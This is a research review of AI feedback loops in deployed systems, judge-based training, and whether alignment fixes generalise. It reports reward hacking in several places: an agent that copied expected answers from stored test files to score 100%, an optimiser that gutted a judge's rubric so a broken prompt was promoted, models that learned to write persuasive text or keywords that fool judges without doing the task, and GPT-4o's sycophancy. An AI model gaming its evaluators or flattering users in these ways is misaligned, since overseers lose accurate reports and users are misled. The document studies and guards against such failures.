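| Change per user | New model alone | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestions accepted** | +2.9% (not significant) | +4.4% (not significant) |
| **Suggestions dismissed** | +12.2% | −10.1% |
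| **Accepted characters still there after 30 seconds** | −13.3% | −3.3% (not significant) |
| **Time until a suggestion appears** | −10.8% | −11.0% |

On its own, the new model was faster but worse for users. The offline test did not show this because it compared the new model with only half of the system it was replacing. The team had also tried to prevent the loss of retained text by adding training examples and a second grader that penalised incomplete suggestions. Five of the ten candidates in this stage still showed a significant loss after five minutes.

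Both changes in dismissals are borderline. Neither the rise nor the fall remains significant after correction for the 12 outcomes measured in each experiment, although the loss of retained text does. The two columns come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is not a randomised result. Another experiment kept the model fixed and changed only the editor, which stopped showing suggestions the programmer had already ignored. This change reduced dismissals by 22%. Much of the improvement that a user would notice therefore came from the software around the model, and an operator that looked only at releases of the whole system might have attributed it to training.

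Gong and colleagues also checked whether offline scores predicted live results across 20 candidates. Candidates that scored higher on a benchmark of simulated editing sessions tended to have more suggestions dismissed in live use (rank correlations of 0.84 in the first stage and 0.60 in the second). In a more successful benchmark, a judge assessed each candidate's suggestion in light of what the programmer had done with an earlier one. Candidates with a higher ratio of acceptances to rejections on this benchmark tended to have fewer dismissals in live use (−0.71 and −0.45). With at most ten experiments in each stage, none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction, so the results don't show that any offline test can replace a live one.

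*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's loop for training the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The loop uses a *reward model*, a language model trained on people's choices between replies, to score replies. For each logged conversation, the reward model scores several candidate replies, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if it passes a threshold. The same kind of score then guides reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues also tried predicting five user signals, such as emoji reactions and written feedback. They kept only two to choose training examples: the chance that the user continues the conversation and the chance of a thumbs-up.

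Meta ran a seven-day randomised test of each of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch. The tests measured how regularly people engaged with the characters (breadth) and, among those who engaged at all, how much they did so (depth). Seven versions improved both. The largest improvements were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception. It raised breadth by 0.05% but lowered depth by 2.9%. On users' conversations, the reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, higher than the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testing, the share was only 43.7%. An operator relying on the first figure would have expected an unusually good release. Nie and colleagues now treat anything above 65% as a warning, although one failed version is little evidence for setting the limit there.

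The tests are good evidence that most releases increased engagement, but not that the characters became more accurate or better for their users, since a false but entertaining reply can keep someone chatting. Each release also combined new data with other changes, so the tests can't isolate the effect of the reward model's selections.

### Loops that edit rules

The delivery company SF Express uses a loop that improves written rules without changing the model's weights. Its auditors decide appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. In *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model first drafts decision rules from records of the auditors' work. Each round then applies the rules to past cases and treats any disagreement with the auditor's decision as an error. The loop groups the errors by cause: a missing rule, a wrong rule or a conflict between rules. It keeps a correction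 only if it doesn't make the rules wrong on cases they previously got right.

Some of the rules that emerged were unwritten conventions. In one round, accuracy fell from 90% to 70% because the audit system displays a parcel's current liability code, which the reviewer may have just changed. The fix was to rely on the reviewer's words instead of the code.

For live use, SF Express turned the rules into 1,193 lines of ordinary code, which decides appeals without calling a language model. On 1,462 cases the team had not used to refine the rules, the code was right 77.3% of the time. Approving every appeal would have been right 76.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 993 cases the team had used, the code scored 79.6%, compared with 74.6% for approving everything and 72.7% for the language model it replaced. Unlike approving everything, the code does reject some of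 the appeals that deserve rejection.

Zha and colleagues describe a 22-day deployment covering 3,349 cases. That number is also the combined size of their three test sets, one of which predates the deployment. The auditors saw the system's answer before giving their own, which may have swayed them towards it and inflated its measured accuracy. Zha and colleagues suggest having some auditors decide without seeing the answer, but have not yet done this.

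The best evidence for the loop comes from a case where someone who knew the work bypassed it, replacing the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without checking it against old cases. Accuracy fell to about 67%, below that of a model with no rules. Rules can also lower a strong model's accuracy. On a separate set of 139 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.7% without rules and 77.2% with the refined rules, while the code scored 74.1%.

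Argonne National Laboratory has built a loop that diagnoses failures in its assistant, which answers questions about the laboratory's supercomputers. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) had judges check whether the retrieved passages were sufficient for an answer and, if not, whether the information existed anywhere in the documents. This separates failed searches from gaps in the documentation. Across 2,174 exchanges, the share of failures without an identifiable cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. In a sample of 150, the diagnosis matched the experts' in 123 cases, up from 108. By November 2026, no documentation change from the loop had passed human approval and reached the assistant, so there was no effect on users to measure.

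### The deployments compared

| Deployment | What raised the flag | What changed | Main result | Control | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airbnb** | Support staff, with a judge as filter | Search, ranking and drafting models | Recall 0.634 to 0.708; use of drafts +4.5% | Original system, mostly on stored cases | Effect on customers; the filter's own contribution |
| **NVIDIA** | Thumbs-down ratings and a judge | Router and rephrasing model | Same routing accuracy, much smaller model | Old models on stored or synthetic questions | Whether complaints fell |
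| **T-Tech** | Operators' rejections | Model and critic | Operator time −39% | Human operators, randomised | What retraining added |
| **Cursor** | User behaviour | Agent's weights | Edits kept +2.28%; dissatisfied follow-ups −3.13% | A/B test without published sample size | Margin of error; edit rate |
| **GitHub Copilot** | Judge, plus failures found in testing | Model, then editor software | Model alone: retained text −13.3% | Previous system, randomised | The judge's own contribution |
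| **Meta** | Reward model, annotators and user signals | Character model | Engagement up in 7 of 8 releases | Previous version, randomised | Accuracy; benefit to users |
| **SF Express** | Disagreement with auditors | Written rules and code | 77.3% on unused cases | Approving everything: 76.6% | Accuracy with independent auditors |
| **Argonne** | Judges and fixed rules | Only the diagnosis so far | Failures without a known cause: 41.4% to 14.2% | Earlier diagnosis; expert labels | Any effect on users |
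| **Meituan (CARE)** | Judge with independent review | Agent's weights | Confirmed failures 6.42% to 1.97% in simulation | First version; GPT-5.4 for live ratings | Share of failures the judge misses |

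## How does training exploit an evaluator's errors, and which checks limit this?

Training on a judge's scores can teach a model to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards, as happened when Cursor's agent learned to avoid difficult edits. If a company only reads the scores, each mistake makes just one score wrong. The damage from training depends less on how many mistakes the judge makes than on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

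### Training on what the judge accepts

Suppose a judge accepts sound outputs with probability t and defective ones with probability f. (In the earlier terms, t is the judge's specificity and f is one minus its recall.) The operator throws away everything the judge rejects and trains the next version on the rest. The odds of soundness, meaning the number of sound outputs for each defective one, then change like this:

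new odds = old odds × (t ÷ f)

This assumes the ideal case, in which the new version reproduces the accepted data exactly. Each further round multiplies the odds by t/f again.

If 80% of outputs are sound, the odds are 4 to 1. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.5, one round raises the odds to 7.2 to 1, or 88% sound, and ten rounds raise the share of sound outputs above 99.9%. A judge that misses half of all defects can therefore remove nearly all of them over repeated rounds. But if the judge accepts defective outputs slightly more often than sound ones, with f = 0.95, each round lowers the odds by about 5%, and after ten rounds only 70% of outputs are sound.

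A real agent has several kinds of defect, and an average value of f can hide the dangerous one. In this example, 19% of outputs have ordinary defects, which the judge accepts half the time. Another 1% contain a defect that the judge likes, perhaps a confident false assurance, which it accepts 95% of the time:

| Rounds | Sound | Ordinary defects | Favoured defect | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
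| **0** | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 82.5% |
| **1** | 87.3% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 85.4% |
| **8** | 97.9% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 90.0% |
| **20** | 96.4% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 90.2% |
| **50** | 84.3% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 90.8% |
| **100** | 26.4% | 0.0% | 73.6% | 93.7% |

The agent improves for eight rounds and then gets worse, but the judge's pass rate never falls. The pass rate can't fall because every round increases the share of whatever the judge accepts most often. The operator could not have predicted the decline from the judge's overall recall before training, which was 48%, because the defect that training favoured made up only a twentieth of all defects.

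A preference this slight would barely affect a loop with five rounds, like Meituan's. Reinforcement learning is a bigger concern because it makes hundreds of small updates and can introduce defects that were not in the original outputs. CARE trains on repairs instead of accepted outputs, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

### Random errors slow training, systematic errors steer it

In the formula, training helps whenever t is greater than f. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for a common kind of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. The expected gap between the adjusted scores of sound and defective attempts is:

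gap = (t − f) ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and t − f is Youden's J, which also appeared in the correction for flag rates. Defective attempts disappear when J is positive and become dominant when it is negative. A noisier judge slows learning but eventually leads to the same result. Rad and colleagues checked this by corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

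Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got a similar result with an 8-billion-parameter model. With accurate tests, training raised its score on 90 unseen programming problems from 49 to 89 out of 100. When they reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of the groups of attempts, the model still finished within a point of 89, though the margin of error allows a loss of nearly 3 points. When they reversed 40% of the groups, the score dropped substantially.

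Both studies drew the errors at random, so the model had no pattern to learn. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors have patterns. The model's true score peaked at 87 with a 30-billion-weight judge. With a 4-billion-weight judge, it peaked at 70 and then fell to 65 while the judge's own scores kept rising. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which kind of error lowered the score.

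In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added one kind of error at a time to an accurate checker. They trained two small models on sums with decimals. Training with the accurate checker raised the models' scores from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Error added to the checker | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Random mistakes** | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
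| **Rejects correct answers in a common format** | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| **Rejects every answer in English** | Rose much more slowly, once the models had found ways round the language check |
| **Accepts answers close to the right one** | Stopped at a lower level |
| **Accepts anything containing a polite opening word** | Stopped at a lower level |
| **Accepts anything containing the name of a programming language** | Collapsed to nearly zero |

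Wrongly rejecting good answers was much less harmful than wrongly accepting bad ones, because a model can learn to avoid those rejections but still has to solve the problem. The two keywords had different effects because the model wrote differently after each one. After the polite word, it worked through the problem as usual. The name of the programming language led it to write imitation code and make up the output, so rewarding that keyword also rewarded bad arithmetic.

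Egashira and colleagues define a pattern's *conditional advantage* as the average true advantage of outputs containing it over other attempts at the same problem. A common pattern tends to cause a collapse if this value is negative and to stall progress if it is positive. A rare pattern with a negative value usually fades.

The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the trained models performed. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true value. The checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it ended up worse. An operator therefore needs to look at which defects a judge accepts, as well as how many.

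Using the accurate checker at every tenth step rescued most of the stalled runs, but the collapsing run needed it at every second step. In most cases the models kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct answers. For an agent that issues refunds, the equivalent would be to check some of the training rewards against the payment database. This works only for failures that leave a record. Arithmetic is also much simpler than customer service, so operators cannot assume that one step in ten would be enough.

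### Many rounds of filtering and retraining

A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse and less varied, which researchers call *model collapse*. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, showed that an imperfect filter can prevent it. In their theory, training on filtered labels succeeds if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below:

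breakdown point = 1 ÷ (1 + f/t)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.5, this is 64%. Below that point the trained model becomes perfectly accurate in a single round, and above it the model becomes perfectly wrong. The change is much more abrupt than in the table because Feng and colleagues studied simple classifiers with unlimited data, which follow the majority of their examples instead of copying the errors. A language model probably falls between the two.

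A more capable model doesn't always choose better training data. In one study, retraining Llama-2 on its own news summaries gave worse results when the newer Llama-3 chose the summaries than when Llama-2 chose them itself.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering and retraining moves the model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. The early rounds usually help because filtering removes noise. Later, if the verifier is biased, progress stops or reverses. A stricter filter moves the model to the verifier's estimate faster.

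Their experiments fit this account. An image generator first trained on only 500 real handwritten digits was retrained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own output that a verifier rated most realistic. Its final score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without a filter the images degraded badly, and with weaker verifiers the gains stopped early or reversed. The verifier had been trained on far more real digits than the generator, so much of the improvement came from data outside the loop. The outside frontier model has the same role in CARE.

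### Rising scores and falling quality

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without improving what the score was meant to measure. The standard demonstration dates from 2023, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against a learned reward model and found that, past a certain point, more training lowered the score from a more trusted one. *RubricArmor* (2026) traces the line from that result to recent work on rubrics, which turn out to have the same weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

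judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the evaluator's score, which is the sum of the output's true quality, the evaluator's bias and random noise. The noise averages out over many examples, but the model can learn to increase the bias, which is often easier than improving quality.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how training exploits a judge's errors by training a model with 7 billion weights on medical and science questions. One judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers during training. Three frontier models not used in training then scored them again. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three frontier models.

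With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. Although that is a different measure, the comparison shows that a judge's errors can come to dominate what a model learns even when the initial error rate is modest. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain later in training.

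The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They passed a criterion when the answer met only part of it, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted related content in place of what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. The rule of one aspect per criterion should reduce how often judges pass a partly met criterion.

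The rubric was also incomplete, so a better judge did not solve the whole problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

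About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A model could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the rubric. Criteria such as "apologises for the problem" and "explains the refund policy" in a shop's rubric would carry the same risk. Adding negative criteria may help, and the operator can also compare old and new versions of the model without the rubric before release.

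Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, then calculates how likely it would have been to write them without it. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model learns the rubric, and when it stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the frontier models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). But it doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out, and with the strong judge it kept shrinking to the end even as answers got worse by the rubric-free measure.

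### Using a second judge as an alarm

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. Every 20 training steps, both judges score the same answers to questions outside the training set. A gap that grows because one score rises while the other falls is a sign of reward hacking, whereas a difference in leniency alone would keep the gap constant. The method also leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at random in each step, which makes it harder for the model to learn to satisfy one fixed list.

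In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to train several smaller judges, then trained models against the smaller ones. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Every model trained against a judge that did not reason eventually got near-perfect scores from that judge, while its scores from the reference judge fell. Making these judges larger only delayed the fall. A gap like this between two judges' scores can reveal that a model is exploiting one judge's errors, but the check fails if the model learns something that persuades both.

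When the training judges had learned to reason from the reference judge's own reasoning, the reference scores rose too. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the models trained this way and found that it had learned to write text that persuaded judges to give high scores, without doing the tasks. The trick also worked on a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where this small 2024 model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times but failed to counter the trick.

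The judges' accuracy before training was a poor guide to the results of training. The best judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge almost as well as the best judge with reasoning (88 versus 89, where 100 is perfect agreement), but training with them produced very different models. A second judge is still useful because it caught the simpler cases. But a steady gap between two judges doesn't prove that the agent is improving, and here a person would have found the problem by reading a handful of outputs.

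### What went wrong in one set of production loops

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running loops that rewrite prompts automatically. They worked on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality, and never changed a model's weights. An optimiser proposed new wording and the loop kept it if the score improved. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes, and counts eleven although the paper lists twelve:

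| Source of the error | Failures |
|---|---|
| **Judge** | Leniency; treating trivial faults as worse than serious ones; rejecting valid explanations with unfamiliar wording; giving a score before reasoning |
| **Scoring software** | Default scores for unreadable replies; crashes on correct answers in a new format; a text-overlap rule that fails correct quotations |
| **Reference labels** | Labels reversed by a software bug; a case with an impossible expected answer |
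| **Optimiser** | Copying stored answers; imitating the judge's preferred wording; fitting a small calibration set |

The judge could be very lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

One loop revised the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to reduce the average difference between its ratings and the reference ratings. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote replies that the software couldn't read, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer on average to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the broken prompt. A person found the problem later.

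Wahi runs mechanical checks before any model reviews a change, and no model can approve a change that fails one. Ordinary code limits how many instructions and examples one change can add, looks for new instructions to use tools, and confirms that the edited prompt still has its required output format. An operator should also count unreadable replies as errors instead of giving them a default score. These rules catch only the problems their authors anticipated. For example, Wahi's scan for tool instructions looks for known phrases, so it would miss instructions worded differently.

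An agent scored 100% on 47 contract cases by copying the expected answers from a folder of earlier test results. Without the files and tools, it scored 68%. Agents on five other test sets also scored 100% this way, against true scores of 35% to 89%. The cheating came to light because the agent had "passed" a case whose expected answer mistakenly treated a full stop as a serious breach of contract, a conclusion no honest analysis would reach.

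Wahi now removes the agents' access to such files and plants cases that no honest agent can pass. A perfect score triggers an audit. The planted cases should never count towards a training reward, or the loop would favour agents that pass them. They also detect only leaked answers. They would miss an agent that imitates phrases the judge scores highly, or one that gets the planted cases wrong on purpose. If an agent copied answers in a random tenth of cases, one planted case would catch it 10% of the time and ten would catch it 65% of the time.

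In another loop, the optimiser found that the judge favoured explanations containing certain terms, and instructed the agent to use them every time. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in the documents.

Wahi separates the roles so that one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change, a third reviews it, and none of them can apply it. Google recommends a similar separation. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, say that whatever proposes a fix should never grade it. In their system, a separate service assigns the scores and a person approves the plan and the fix. They also advise treating the scores as a guide to direction rather than as the truth.

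Separating the model that proposes changes from the grader stops it from approving its own work, but it can still learn what the grader accepts. In Wahi's system, the proposing model can revise a rejected draft up to three times after seeing the reviewer's objections, so the final draft may be better or just more persuasive. In Google's example, the same coding agent wrote the rubric for testing whether a travel planner respected changes of plan, generated the test conversations and then proposed the fix. The share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%, roughly from four conversations to one, but on a measure chosen by the agent that proposed the fix.

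A software bug marked some non-compliant contracts as compliant. When an agent correctly reported that one of them lacked required tax clauses, the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the agent's tax rules. Kumar and colleagues' blind judge caused similar damage one answer at a time, but here a single bad label removed rules that applied to every future contract. None of the checks described so far would reliably catch this, because the change is well-formed and improves the score. A person has to review cases where the agent and the label disagree before the loop counts the agent's answer as an error.

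### Held-out cases and rollback

A held-out set contains cases the optimiser never sees. If the score rises on the optimiser's own cases but not on the held-out ones, the optimiser has probably fitted the change to its own cases. Wahi gives the loop only the overall held-out score, because details of individual failures would let the optimiser tailor changes to those cases.

On the largest set, one optimisation pass raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could move a result by one, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was general, although Wahi considers it good evidence. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases. As with CARE's separate test cases, held-out cases can't reveal a bias in the judge that scores them, because an agent that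 has learned to use wording the judge scores highly will do well on both sets.

The loop also reran the tests after every change and restored the old prompt if the score had dropped. This caught six harmful changes that had passed the mechanical checks and the reviewing model. One had reduced a score from eight of nine cases (89%) to three (33%). The result suggests that having a model read a proposed change is a poor substitute for testing it. But on the largest test set, running the tests took about 45 million tokens, compared with about 15,000 for diagnosing, drafting and reviewing a change.

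Wahi reports 13 rejections and reversals in about fifty iterations. One was the deleted rubric, which a person caught, according to the paper, so the automatic checks account for at most 12. Nobody counted the bad changes that got through, so these figures don't show how well the system works.

### Rewriting the judge's rubric

Another response is to fix the judge. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the code-quality judge, comparing its scores with reference scores for 54 code directories:

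| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 |
| **2** | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 of 54 | 0.69 |
| **3** | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 of 54 | 0.69 |
| **4** | Step-by-step checks | 24 of 54 | 0.65 |
| **5** | Maximum scores for a similar fault in interface code | 23 of 54 | 0.72 |
| **6** | Explanation before the score | 28 of 54 | 0.57 |

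Rounds 2 to 5 changed the rubric's criteria and did not improve the results. Round 6 left the rubric alone and made the judge write its explanation before its score. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than adding guidance. This is plausible, and it fits Soumik's finding that reasoning first was the only correction that never lowered agreement. But the evidence that reordering worked is weaker than the evidence that rewriting the rubric failed. The last round beat the original by only three directories, and a model, not a person, had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores.

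The judge also did much better on the cases used to tune it, matching 80% of the reference scores on a calibration set of 15 directories but only 52% on all 54 with the same prompt. An operator that tunes a judge on expert-checked traces needs a separate set of them to measure the judge's recall and precision.

Wahi's account covers one group's systems and models from a single family, and its tests were small and ran only once. It is good evidence that these failures happen in practice, but not of how common they are. Training weights may produce different failures from editing prompts, and those failures would be harder to spot than a missing rubric.

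### Staged release

All the checks so far happen before most users get the new version. A staged release, which starts with a small share of users, can reveal problems the tests didn't cover, particularly if the operator looks at outcomes that don't depend on the judge, such as refunds actually paid or customers who come back with the same complaint.

Rare failures can still get through. In a trial of 200 conversations, a failure whose rate had doubled from 1% to 2% would appear about four times instead of twice, which could easily be chance. Some failures, such as the kettle customer's missing refund, may also be discovered only after the trial has ended.

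Going back to the old version stops new harm, but it doesn't undo a wrongly paid refund or the disclosure of an address. Conversations from the bad version may also already be in the next training set, so an operator needs to record which version produced each conversation. It can then remove the bad version's conversations or have people check them before training again.

### The EU rule on feedback loops

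Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and take suitable measures against such feedback loops. A system that screens job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but an ordinary shopping assistant usually would not. It is less clear whether the rule covers an operator that retrains offline and releases each version separately.

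The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Operators should check which date now applies to their systems.

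## Do these loops improve alignment beyond the behaviour they score?

An agent is *aligned* to the extent that it does what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations that nobody has tested. Suppose the online shop retrains its agent on the kettle repair and many others like it, and the judge stops finding false promises about refunds. The agent may have dropped only that habit. It may have become more honest in general and also stopped inventing delivery dates. Or it may have learned that someone compares refund promises with the payment record, and be careful only where it expects a check. The refund scores would look the same in all three cases.

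### Sycophancy at OpenAI, before and after scoring

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the problem was probably caused partly by a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

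Before release, the update looked good in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Users' approval counted in both the training reward and the A/B test, so the test was unlikely to catch a model that had learned to win approval.

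To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast, non-reasoning version, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live and offline results are close, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to do well on test conversations.

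OpenAI designed the score, trained on it and did all the measuring. It does not give the share of live replies that were sycophantic, the sample size or a margin of error. It also doesn't say whether the live measurement used the same scorer as the training. If the scorer was the same, both would miss any sycophancy it can't recognise, as with Meituan's inspection. OpenAI had people check the automatic grader it uses to detect factual errors, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time, but it describes no such check for sycophancy. GPT-5 was also a new model, so the reward may not explain the whole drop.

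Changes in other behaviour were mixed. Compared with GPT-4o, the fast version of GPT-5 was significantly better at refusing to help with illicit activities, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation (OpenAI's reviewers judged the extra sexual exploitation violations to be of low severity). There is no reason to think the sycophancy training caused these declines, but they show that one scored behaviour can improve greatly while others get worse.

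### Replies to people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* described a similar loop for users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or an unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each area, and used them to train the model and to measure it before and after release. More than 170 clinicians contributed by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies or rating them.

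The table shows how much less common undesired replies became. The first two columns compare the new version of GPT-5 with the one from August, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o:

| Area | Live traffic | Automatic tests | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis, mania and similar** | −65% | −89% (from 73% to 8%) | −39% |
| **Self-harm and suicide** | −65% | −61% (from 23% to 9%) | −52% |
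| **Emotional reliance** | about −80% | −94% (from 50% to 3%) | −42% |

The clinicians' ratings of 1,814 replies in difficult conversations are the most independent evidence, although clinicians from the same network had helped to define a good reply. These ratings show the smallest reductions. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and that much disagreement tends to make two models look more alike than they are. The different comparison model could also explain part of why the reductions are smaller.

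The automatic tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases this way favours any new model. If an old and a new model are equally good and each fails on a random 10% of conversations, the new model would pass about 90% of a test made up only of the old model's failures.

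The live figures are hard to measure because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, even a detector with 99.9% specificity would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

The company also changed more than the model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in early September that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that tests of this routing had begun. The new model followed on 3 October. For self-harm, OpenAI explicitly credits both the new model and additional safeguards for the reduction in live use. Routing can't explain the clinicians' results in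 the same way, because the clinicians rated replies from particular models. The evidence that the scored behaviour improved is therefore fairly good, but the 65% to 80% reduction is for the whole product and can't be credited to the new model alone.

### Ten failures in small models

Public benchmarks allow a cleaner test of whether an improvement extends beyond the scored cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. The agents worked on one failure at a time, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. They proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its benchmark scores and tried again.

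For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to improve the model's scores on all of them. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or instruction following.

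For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved performance on a held-out benchmark. The best methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large too. Chen and colleagues also audited the models in simulated scenarios designed to provoke the failure over one, three or five turns, and the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

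These results show that training can reduce a failure in situations unlike the scored ones. They do not show that reducing deception also reduces sycophancy, because each held-out benchmark measured the same failure that the training targeted. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can make another worse, so they had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model. The training targeted this same audit, so the result is weaker evidence of generalisation. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which matters for a loop that keeps training the model.

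### When an improvement carries over to other behaviour

Training on the failing cases themselves often has narrow effects. In experiments on older Claude models, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a different task from acting well, cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) still described alignment training as often generalising poorly, with efforts to shape Claude's character frequently changing its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

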